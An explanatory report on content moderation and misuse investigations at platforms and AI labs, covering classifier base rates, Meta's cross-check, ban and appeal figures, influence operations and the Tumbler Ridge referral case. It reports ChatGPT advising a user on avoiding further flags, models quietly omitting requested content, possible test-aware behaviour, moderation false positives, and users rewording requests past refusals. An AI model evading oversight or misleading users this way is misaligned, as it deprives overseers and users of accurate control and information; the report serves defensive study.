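Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning an act of violence. A classifier checks each user once a week, catching 99% of the people planning violence and wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Each week it will flag about 1,190 people who are planning violence and 1.2 million who aren't. Its precision is about 0.1%, meaning it flags roughly a thousand innocent people for each person planning violence.

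Reviewing all 1.2 million flags at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 full-time reviewers.

The lab can add a second stage, in which a slower model reads the whole conversation. Suppose this stage keeps 95% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers then look at the history of the remaining accounts, which might show that one user has been writing a crime novel for six months and that another keeps asking about the same school. Suppose the reviewers keep 90% of the true cases that reach them and 2% of the false ones.

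| Stage | People planning violence | Other people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,188 | 1,199,999 | 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second model | 1,129 | 12,000 | 8.6% |
| Still flagged after the account review | 1,016 | 240 | 81% |

In this example, the odds that a given user is planning violence are one to a million before any check. The classifier is 990 times as likely to flag a planner as anyone else (99% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 990. The second model multiplies them by 95 and the account review by 45. Together, the three checks multiply the odds by about 4.2 million, which gives final odds of about four to one. Each check alone multiplies the odds by far less than the million needed to reach even odds.

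Each stage also loses some true cases. The classifier missed only 12 of the 1,200 planners, but after the last stage the lab had missed a total of 184.

The example's assumption that the stages make unrelated mistakes is optimistic. A realistic thriller could fool the second model for the same reason it fooled the classifier. If the second model let through 20% of the false cases instead of 1%, the final list would contain 4,800 innocent people and its precision would fall to 17%. This is a good reason to have the stages use different evidence. Account history is valuable because it adds facts that aren't in the flagged conversation.

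It also matters what the 0.1% refers to. If it applied to each message, a harmless user who sent 50 messages a week would have a nearly 5% chance of at least one false flag that week (again assuming the mistakes are unrelated). The classifier would flag more than 50 million innocent people a week.

The same classifier would work well for a common harm. If one account in a hundred were sending spam, 91% of the accounts it flagged would be spammers, and the lab could reasonably limit those accounts automatically. A lab shouldn't reuse a spam threshold for violence merely because the classifier's error rates are the same.

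Graduated penalties let a lab respond to weak evidence without treating it as proof. If only one in 1,000 flags is correct, a ban based on a flag would be indefensible, but a more careful answer from the model might be fine. A novelist flagged by mistake loses little if the chatbot leaves out some operational detail.

### Cross-check, or extra review for important people

Meta started its cross-check programme out of a reasonable worry that some of its millions of daily moderation mistakes would affect a head of state, a journalist in a war zone or a large advertiser. It kept lists of accounts whose posts it wouldn't remove until more people had reviewed them. The whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 showed that the programme covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight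 Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

When Meta's systems flagged a post from a listed account, the post stayed up while a regional team reviewed it. If that team agreed that the post broke the rules, a specialist team reviewed it again, and hard cases could go on to lawyers, public policy staff and senior leaders. The Oversight Board counted up to five reviews, including the initial one. Any reviewer could end the process by clearing the post, so removal required agreement at every stage.

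This design favours leaving posts up even if every reviewer is careful. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears a rule-breaking post 10% of the time, independently of the others. Four extra reviews would then clear about a third of the rule-breaking posts that reached them.

The process was also slow. Meta took more than five days on average to reach a decision, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Posts get most of their views while they are new, so many removals came too late to matter. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed it 56 million times before Meta took it down. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

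The extra reviews caught mistakes. Reviewers overturned between 30% and 90% of the initial decisions on listed accounts, depending on the period. But Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, and without such tracking the company couldn't know whether the programme worked.

Meta later extended extra review to ordinary users' posts. An algorithm chose the posts, partly by how likely the initial decision was to be wrong, and reviewers overturned 70% to 80% of the decisions they looked at. But they had to review listed accounts' posts first, and if nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. As a result, Meta was probably removing many posts that its own algorithm had correctly identified as wrongly flagged.

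The choice of accounts was the more basic problem. Meta included business partners, and one factor in its choices was the seniority of the executives who would have to sort out a mistake. Separate "technical corrections" completely blocked enforcement of particular rules against particular accounts about a thousand times a day.

The Board wanted Meta to separate accounts that matter for human rights from those that matter commercially, hide severe violations during review, and stop protecting business accounts that often broke the rules. In its response, Meta agreed to separate the two groups where possible but declined to let users apply for protection. It also said it had no plans to publish its detailed criteria, because people might manipulate them. In April 2024, Meta renamed the list-based part of the programme.

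### Exemptions at labs

Labs now treat some users differently too. OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes let approved security professionals and biologists make requests that the company blocks for others. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that GPT-5.6 models completed between 1.5% and 95% of the same set of cybersecurity prompts, depending on the variant and the account's level of access.

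Trusted Access has a better justification than cross-check had. A security firm needs working attack code to test its clients' defences, while a celebrity has no similar need to break a rule against nudity. Vetting also lowers the base rate of criminal requests, because a request for attack code from a known security firm is much less likely to be criminal than the same request from an anonymous account.

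But vetting shows only who the customer was when it applied. Someone who steals an approved account gets its privileges, and an employee of an approved firm may misuse them. OpenAI limits access in managed workspaces to approved internal users and work, and doesn't let firms extend it to their own customers. That is sensible, but OpenAI also has to check that firms comply.

With large customers, labs face a more direct form of the problem that damaged cross-check. A lab that earns millions from one customer has a reason to hesitate before suspending it, even if the customer has no formal exemption. The Board recommended that the people who decide sensitive cases not report to the teams that manage relationships with the users concerned. The equivalent at a lab would be to keep sales staff out of decisions on exemptions and bans.

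Other lessons from cross-check apply to AI labs. Exemptions should cover a named activity and expire unless someone renews them. Meta eventually made most of its listings expire after a year, but not those for governments. The lab should keep monitoring exempt accounts, hold back the most dangerous answers while staff check them, and measure the exempt group's misuse separately. A customer with an urgent problem may dislike the delay, so the lab needs enough reviewers to keep it short, and Meta had too few.

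### What is known about bans and appeals at labs

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The latest, in its *System Trust and Reporting*, are far higher than those for the previous half-year.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
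| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The 11.4 million bans include accounts from unsupported countries and other breaches of the terms of service, so the total doesn't measure how many people tried to do something dangerous. The share of users who appealed hardly changed, but appeals became three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of accounts, and the totals don't show which of these explains the increase.

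The appeal figures also don't give an error rate. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic got 0.4% of its bans wrong. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million mistakes. The first estimate leaves out innocent people who gave up. The second is probably much too high, since spammers with hundreds of accounts have little reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff recheck a random sample of bans without telling them which users had appealed.

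Platforms reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission counts 165 million internal appeals under the Digital Services Act, of which 30% succeeded. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic is more accurate, because many of the platforms' decisions concern single posts, while a lab's bans concern whole accounts.

EU users can also take disputes to outside bodies. One of these, the Appeals Centre Europe, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. This isn't the platforms' error rate either, since users choose which cases to bring. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) also describes a large number of default rulings, in which the user won because the platform never supplied the content. The report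 calls on platforms to ensure users can challenge account suspensions too.

OpenAI publishes less about its bans worldwide. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives global figures for child safety reports and government data requests, but no total for bans or appeals. Its DSA reports cover only the EU. According to the accuracy section of the 2024 report, staff usually review the violations that lead to an account's termination. The section also reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, but this relative improvement doesn't show how many bans were wrong.

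OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service in its 2025 figures. It may also record several actions against one piece of content. The number of "suspensions" therefore overstates how many people lost access, perhaps by a lot.

Appeals can also be slow. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for reports, appeals and complaints, with more time for complex reports. The campaign group CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test of the company's EU form for reporting harmful content, conducted from the account of an invented 13-year-old girl. The test was small and covered reports rather than appeals, but both depend on someone reading what users submit.

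*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study that compared the policies of 14 text and image generators, is the best evidence on how users experience moderation. Only five of the 14 clearly explained how to appeal without going to court, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked requests.

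They also analysed 130 Reddit threads about creative work with six of the tools. Users reported that the filters generally stopped obvious abuse, such as pornography and scams, but complained of false positives on five of the six tools. One user believed that an image generator had blocked the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait because of its violent meaning. Another got so many warnings "for nothing" that they stopped using the tool.

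The explanations users got often didn't help. When one user asked why ChatGPT had censored one of four pencil sketches of foxes, it replied that it didn't know. A separate filter may have blocked the picture, leaving the chatbot to guess at the reason. Another person waited five months to get an OpenAI account back.

The study shows which failures to look for, but not how often they occur in today's tools, because people with complaints are more likely to post on Reddit and the threads date from 2024 or earlier. A lab could fix the fox problem by telling the user the filter's actual reason, at least for rules that abusers couldn't exploit if they knew more about them.

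Some newer refusals are harder to notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes answers from models such as GPT-5 that appear to comply but don't do what the user asked. For example, when a user wants the exact words of a passage, a model might paraphrase it and leave out the demeaning language. This can be a good compromise if the user is told what was left out. Otherwise the user, like someone whose post a platform has quietly hidden, may never know there was a decision to appeal.

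## Investigating organised adversaries and testing your own defences

When a platform keeps removing a gang's fake job offers, the gang can reword them, which chatbots now make almost effortless. It is much harder to move to new servers, build up hundreds of accounts with believable histories, or get staff to work different hours. Platform investigators therefore rely more on how a group of accounts behaves than on what it posts.

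Facebook used the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. In a public video, Gleicher (2018), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, distinguished it from "fake news". Sophie Zhang, in *Briefing to California Senate Judiciary Committee*, explained the difference with two examples. A claim that cats and dogs are the same species is misinformation, whoever makes it. If 10,000 fake accounts post that cats are adorable, the message is harmless but the accounts are still inauthentic.

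Content can also point investigators to the wrong people. According to a Facebook report quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, deceptive campaigns reuse real posts to build an audience, while real people unknowingly share memes the campaigns made. Coordination isn't enough evidence either, because political campaigns routinely ask supporters to post the same message. Facebook's definition therefore required fake accounts that mislead people.

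The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020). For example, a political party might pay real supporters to post its slogans under their own names. A rule that applies only when fake accounts are used gives staff something they can check, but it leaves cases like this to other rules.

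### Sophie Zhang's warnings

Zhang joined Facebook as a data scientist in January 2018, on a team that dealt with fake engagement, such as likes and comments from fake or stolen accounts. Most of it promoted businesses and individuals. In her spare time, and with her managers' knowledge, she began looking for politicians who benefited from it.

In Honduras, she found an employee of the president openly running a troll farm. She told Ortutay (2021, *Facebook whistleblower*) that her colleagues agreed this was bad but couldn't agree whose job it was to deal with it. The company took nearly a year to act.

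Some of the activity she found used a loophole. Facebook allowed each person only one account, under their real identity, but had no comparable rule for Pages, the profiles it offers to organisations and public figures. A Page can like and comment much as an account can. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party's network was leaving about a million harassing comments a month. It kept office hours, a pattern an investigator could recognise without reading the comments. It started at 9am Baku time, stopped for lunch at 1pm, and took evenings, weekends and national holidays off.

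Zhang's briefing gives this timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Zhang reports the network; the teams for Eastern Europe and the Middle East both say it isn't theirs |
| November 2019 | Azerbaijan arrests protesters, and Zhang raises the case again |
| February 2020 | An investigator confirms the ruling party's involvement |
| April 2020 | Non-essential workers in Azerbaijan go on leave because of Covid, and the network goes quiet |
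| August 2020 | Azerbaijan arrests opposition leaders; Zhang raises the case again, and Facebook opens an official investigation |
| September 2020 | Facebook fires Zhang for poor performance |
| October 2020 | Facebook removes the network |

On her last day, Zhang posted a 7,800-word memo to Facebook's internal forum, saying that she had blood on her hands. She told Ortutay that, as far as she could tell, whether the company acted depended entirely on how much noise she made.

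CIRSD's *Revealed*, an extract from a Guardian investigation, describes internal documents on more than 30 cases in 25 countries. Facebook acted quickly on cases affecting the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland. It acted slowly or not at all in Afghanistan, Iraq, Mongolia, Mexico and much of Latin America. Zhang said this was because most removals in small countries began with a tip from outside Facebook, such as a reporter or an opposition group, and nobody outside had complained about the networks she found.

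She also argued that Facebook's incentives were wrong. Fake accounts mostly harm the public, while the company suffers mainly from bad publicity, which the most effective fake accounts don't cause because nobody notices them. In February 2020, press speculation about a supposedly Russian page led to an urgent investigation, which found that its owner was a real person from North Carolina pretending to be a badly disguised Russian. Facebook was slower to act on real Russian bots that were active in US politics at the time, although Zhang concedes that those had no link to the Russian government and no significant impact.

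Facebook responded that it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities. It said specialised teams had removed more than 150 networks. About half were domestic networks in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

That is good evidence against the idea that Facebook ignored those regions, but it doesn't show how long each case waited or who found it. Zhang was one employee describing cases she had chosen to pursue. Still, Facebook didn't dispute her facts, and the Guardian saw the documents. A lab could avoid the same argument by recording when someone first reported each case and when it acted, then comparing the delays by country.

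### From one lead to a whole network

An investigation usually starts with a lead about one or two suspicious accounts. Anthropic gets leads from its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. A company that depends on outside tips will mostly find operations in places where reporters and campaigners know whom to contact.

The investigator then looks for other accounts that share something with the first, such as a server, a registration email, a creation date or a habit of reposting each other. One shared clue proves little on a large service. Suppose a service has a billion honest accounts, of which 2% joined in the same month as the gang's accounts and one in 10,000 uses the same server. Then 20 million honest accounts match on the month and 100,000 match on the server. If the two clues are unrelated, about 2,000 match on both. But such clues are often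 related. Students at one university, for example, may join in the same month, use the same network and post the same links.

Investigators therefore combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a set of accounts on X that posted text from ChatGPT users whom the company had banned. A second set falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data, but those posts did not seem to come from ChatGPT. Accounts in the second set reposted the first set's material, and members of both quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that tweet were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two sets were probably part of one operation. It also found images in common with an older Chinese operation, but did not think these were enough to prove a connection.

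Attribution, which means working out who is behind the accounts, needs separate evidence. OpenAI noticed that some of the banned users wrote like people in China's public security system, but it couldn't identify their institution. People can also plant clues, as the North Carolinian did with the fake Russian page. A company can ban a network before it knows who is paying for it, but it needs stronger evidence to accuse a government in public.

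The company should usually remove the whole network at once, since operators who lose one account at a time can work out how it was detected and protect the rest. Facebook removed real accounts that were directly involved as well as fake ones, according to its *September 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020). If a government or foreign actor was responsible, it removed everything on the platform connected to the people and organisations behind the operation. But mapping a network takes time, and the network keeps operating while it is being mapped. At a million comments a month, the one in Azerbaijan could have posted more than ten million between Zhang's first report and its removal.

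Publishing the findings lets other companies look for the same people and lets outsiders check the work. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) announced findings on ten networks at once. Twitter gave researchers the underlying material for some of its removals, including datasets shared in June 2020 on operations linked to China, Russia and Turkey, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown*.

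Operators of banned networks often come back. Facebook's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) describes automated and manual checks for networks it had already removed, but the campaign in Azerbaijan had returned less than six months after the ban, according to the Taipei Times (2021), which carried the Guardian's findings. AI labs have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned. Individuals can also evade bans, as the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada did by opening a second ChatGPT account.

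### Sharing fingerprints and other clues

Companies can help each other recognise known harmful images and videos without sharing the files. Each company adds the files' hashes, or digital fingerprints, to a shared database, and the others check new uploads against it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs such a database for terrorist and violent extremist material. In early 2024 it held over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct items, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). That is more than five hashes per item, presumably because edited copies and different hashing methods produce different hashes.

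The technology for matching known images was ready years before the companies agreed to share a database of terrorist material. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, a tool for matching images of child sexual abuse, in 2009. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube didn't announce their shared database until December 2016, and they founded GIFCT the following year.

Disagreement over definitions probably explains much of the delay. Nearly every country bans child sexual abuse images, and American companies already had NCMEC as a clearing house. Countries disagree, however, about which groups are violent extremists, and the same clip may be propaganda in one post and news in another. Competitors also had to trust each other's labels, since one company's mistake could spread to all of them. Letting each company decide whether a matching file broke its own rules made the arrangement easier to accept.

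Fingerprints work less well on chatbot text, because a chatbot can word the same lie differently every time. AI labs therefore share other clues, such as web addresses and account names. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. Security companies had already published reports on the group that sent them.

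### Two investigations at AI labs

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that the company found through a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles and social media posts about African politics. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told the model that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, so OpenAI named the operation "No Bell".

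Investigators looked for the text outside ChatGPT and found some of it on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in countries including Ghana and Kenya. Facebook's public settings showed that some of the Pages' administrators were in Russia and Ukraine. One Page, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called Farmtown5. The operators had apparently acquired it from an unrelated supplier, so it already had a history when they took it over.

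Many of the articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. His photo matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Apart from his name on 53 online articles, the investigators found no credible evidence that he existed.

OpenAI banned the account, and Meta banned the Pages. One Page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but mainstream African news sites had published some of the articles. OpenAI therefore placed the operation at the low end of category four on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

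Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger case, labelled GTG-54002, in which one Claude account wrote stories for about 70 fake news sites. Many of the stories were political rewrites of articles by real journalists. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the sites, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the posts.

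The operation supported different sides in different places and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants, so a search for one political message would have missed the connection between the sites. Someone in France had registered their web addresses over ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on the same hosting setup, which led investigators to a single operator. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025.

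Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but couldn't confirm who had paid for it. It found no evidence that any government was directing the work, and suspected that the customers had a stake in the Congo conflict. The evidence for this seems fairly weak, since only 318 of the articles, or about 4%, were about Congo, although many of the X accounts' first followers posed as Congolese.

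Anthropic banned the account and published a sample of the sites, along with the hosting identifier that linked them. It rated the operation category two because the material had spread only across the network's own sites and accounts.

Anthropic describes this as early disruption, but the operation continued for at least eleven weeks after the simultaneous articles appeared, because the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The operation reached few people, but perhaps mainly because few wanted to read what it published.

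### What a lab sees and what a platform sees

A lab may see a campaign while someone is still planning it. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on X and other sites, alongside memes that its models didn't seem to have made.

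A platform that found the memes would probably not have seen the plan or the staff's report to their bosses. But the refusal didn't stop the campaign. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where no American lab could monitor them.

Some operations use a lab's model for only a small part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose staff used ChatGPT mostly for social media posts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website that were credited to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

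Platforms have a much better view of the audience than AI labs do. In another Russian case, one ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827. Both tweets came from the same prompt, so the difference was probably due to the accounts.

OpenAI could get those numbers because X displays them. It couldn't determine how the tweets got from the ChatGPT user to six different accounts. X might be able to investigate that using its login records.

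Without help from a platform, a lab may have to rely on what operators write about themselves. Anthropic found a company selling an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia. The service's dashboard counted millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures, and the seller had a reason to inflate them. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for livestreams. Anthropic found matching videos on three platforms but couldn't identify all the channels that used the material.

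### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Kelley and colleagues put this question to 43 trust and safety experts from Asia, Europe and North America. They held a six-hour workshop for each of five fields: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Experts in every field thought generative AI would help both attackers and defenders. They expected attacks to outpace existing defences at first, and defenders to catch up later by using AI to detect harmful material, investigate cases and support users.

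Child safety shows why attackers might benefit from AI before defenders do. In 2023, NCMEC received a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme. Its staff could cope because software grouped the copies together. The software couldn't have grouped a million different AI-generated images this way, and they wouldn't match the fingerprints of known files.

The experts' views are informed expectations, and the workshops couldn't test whether defenders will catch up. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which sells generative AI and owns YouTube. The company therefore has an interest in the conclusion that defenders will catch up, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

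The labs' cases are more mixed. Attackers have already gained in hacking, where speed matters a great deal. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools, then kept modifying the tools until they went unnoticed. Such a group used to need days of work to get around a defender's new detection rule.

AI lets one person write thousands of propaganda articles, but producing text was rarely the main difficulty, and AI doesn't supply readers. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine attention, and the widest reach came through state media with existing audiences. This evidence is biased, though, because the labs can describe only the operations they caught, and more careful ones might be doing better.

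### Turning investigations into tests

Real operators often ask a model for routine help. A red team that invents its tests from scratch might miss this by asking the model to write election propaganda and counting the refusals. One Russian-speaking user, who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic, had Claude help score the staff's articles. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring. The operator behind the Malaysian service also responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording, then kept building.

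A red team can turn these cases into tests that continue after the first refusal and measure what the user has built by the end. Other tests should spread the work across many accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did. The team also needs innocent versions, such as an honest radio station that wants to assess its reporters, to check that a new defence doesn't block legitimate requests. Writing tests from child abuse or terrorism cases exposes red teamers to much the same material that moderators see.

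Anthropic has used its investigations this way on a larger scale, analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updating its classifiers to detect the riskiest users. It found that high-risk users no longer stood out for their technical skill, but for how well they orchestrated the AI's work. A test that rated danger by how expert a question sounded would therefore focus on the wrong people.

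Past cases leave out the attackers who never got caught, so a red team still has to invent attacks that nobody has seen.

Testing once before launch isn't enough, partly because even a large test can miss rare failures. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The test can't rule out that rate with much confidence, and at that rate a million attempts by the public would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. This estimate also assumes that the public tries the same things as the red team, and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested and behave better.

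Attackers' methods also change after launch. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, the company had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone. A lab that last tested its defences in mid-2025 could easily have treated such attacks as a remote possibility. Labs should repeat their tests whenever they change a model, give it new tools or see attackers trying something new.

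The results are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. Anthropic's investigators pass their findings to the people responsible for classifiers, policies and product safeguards. But a case like the one in Bangladesh could belong to the staff who control sign-ups, the engineers who build classifiers or the researchers who train the model. Zhang's report on Azerbaijan stalled for a similar reason, because two regional teams each thought it belonged to someone else.

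A lab can reduce that risk by giving every serious finding one named owner and a deadline, and by having a senior person settle disputes about who owns it. Once engineers have a fix, the red team should retry the attack, including variations the engineers haven't seen, because the fix may block only the exact wording in the report. When the fix works, the lab can add the case to the tests every new model has to pass.

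## Deciding when to tell the police about a user

Closing an account may stop a gang from using a lab's model to write fake job offers. It does much less to stop a user who seems to be planning to kill someone, because the danger is outside the product. The lab then has to decide whether to make a referral, which means telling the police about a user without being asked.

US law requires online companies to report any child sexual abuse material they learn of on their services to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, but doesn't require them to search for it. A report may include the file and details of the user and the child, and NCMEC reviews it before sending it to the police. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The number of offenders is probably lower, since OpenAI may report the same user or file more than once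 and also counts follow-up reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (2026) announced a new detection tool and support for police investigators.

Companies mostly use their own judgement to decide whether to report threats of violence, and these reports are far less common than child abuse reports. OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals about possible violence in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If that quarter was typical, the company sends roughly 300 child abuse reports for every referral about violence.

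An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can often recognise the file by its digital fingerprint, but a reviewer who reads a violent message has to predict what its author will do.

### How platforms handled threats

Social media companies faced this problem long before chatbots. US law allows, but doesn't require, an online provider to give the police a user's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Facebook said in its public rules that it would work with the police when it saw a genuine risk of physical harm, which left its staff to decide which risks were genuine. The police can also ask first, and OpenAI counted 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026.

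In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Companies still have to judge when a message is alarming enough to justify suspicion.

Canada considered a stricter system in 2021, when the government proposed that platforms monitor content proactively and report to the police within tight deadlines. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) recalls critics' warnings that platforms would report too much and spy on lawful speech. The government's later bill, which lapsed in 2025, exempted private messages and didn't require platforms to search for harmful content other than child abuse material.

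Platforms have an advantage that labs lack, because friends, classmates and strangers can see a threat on a public page and any of them can call the police. When someone makes a threat in a private chat with an AI, the lab's staff may be the only people who ever read it.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, two at home and six at a secondary school.

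OpenAI confirmed its part in these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

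The attack came eight months after the ban. Even someone who had foreseen it in June could truthfully have said it wasn't imminent, so the criterion may have been a bigger problem than how staff applied it.

What happened inside the company is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the case. Some saw warning signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. Outsiders can't tell from this disagreement whether the managers were careless without knowing how many similar cases staff had argued about and how many of those users never hurt anyone.

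The chats aren't public. A Mother Jones journalist reviewed large parts of both accounts and found them more disturbing than the public had known, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The journalist also reported that ChatGPT had advised the user on avoiding further flags. OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If they hadn't, nobody would have reviewed that account, so a lower threshold for referrals would have made no difference to it.

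O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not reveal "the target, means, and timing" of an attack in a chat. Under the new criteria, the company would have told the police about the account it banned in June. She dated the change to "several months ago". Reporters asked for the exact date and didn't get one, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

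If "several months" is accurate, OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack. It might then have referred this user in time if it had reviewed its recent bans under the new criteria. Canada's AI minister asked for a similar review after the attack, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him reassessments were already under way.

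In a letter dated 23 April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

Five days after the date on that letter, OpenAI published a description of its policy. Under this policy, staff investigate the most serious cases using structured criteria, mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones, and OpenAI notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is firmer than in an earlier post. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarised that post as saying only that reviewers could report such a threat.

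### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April. Their lawyer expected to seek more than US$1 billion (Chiang, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI*). Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September.

The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. They also allege that Altman approved the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a complaint that makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but can't yet prove it.

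Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied it. He told Bond that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, had no part in the original decision, that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, and that public relations plays no role in such cases. Bond doesn't quote him saying who made the decision.

British Columbia announced in July that it would sue too, and on 21 September it said it had filed the suit in California. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the police, that company leaders refused, and that one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims. Nobody can now establish whether a call would have worked, because that depends on what the police would have done with it in June 2025.

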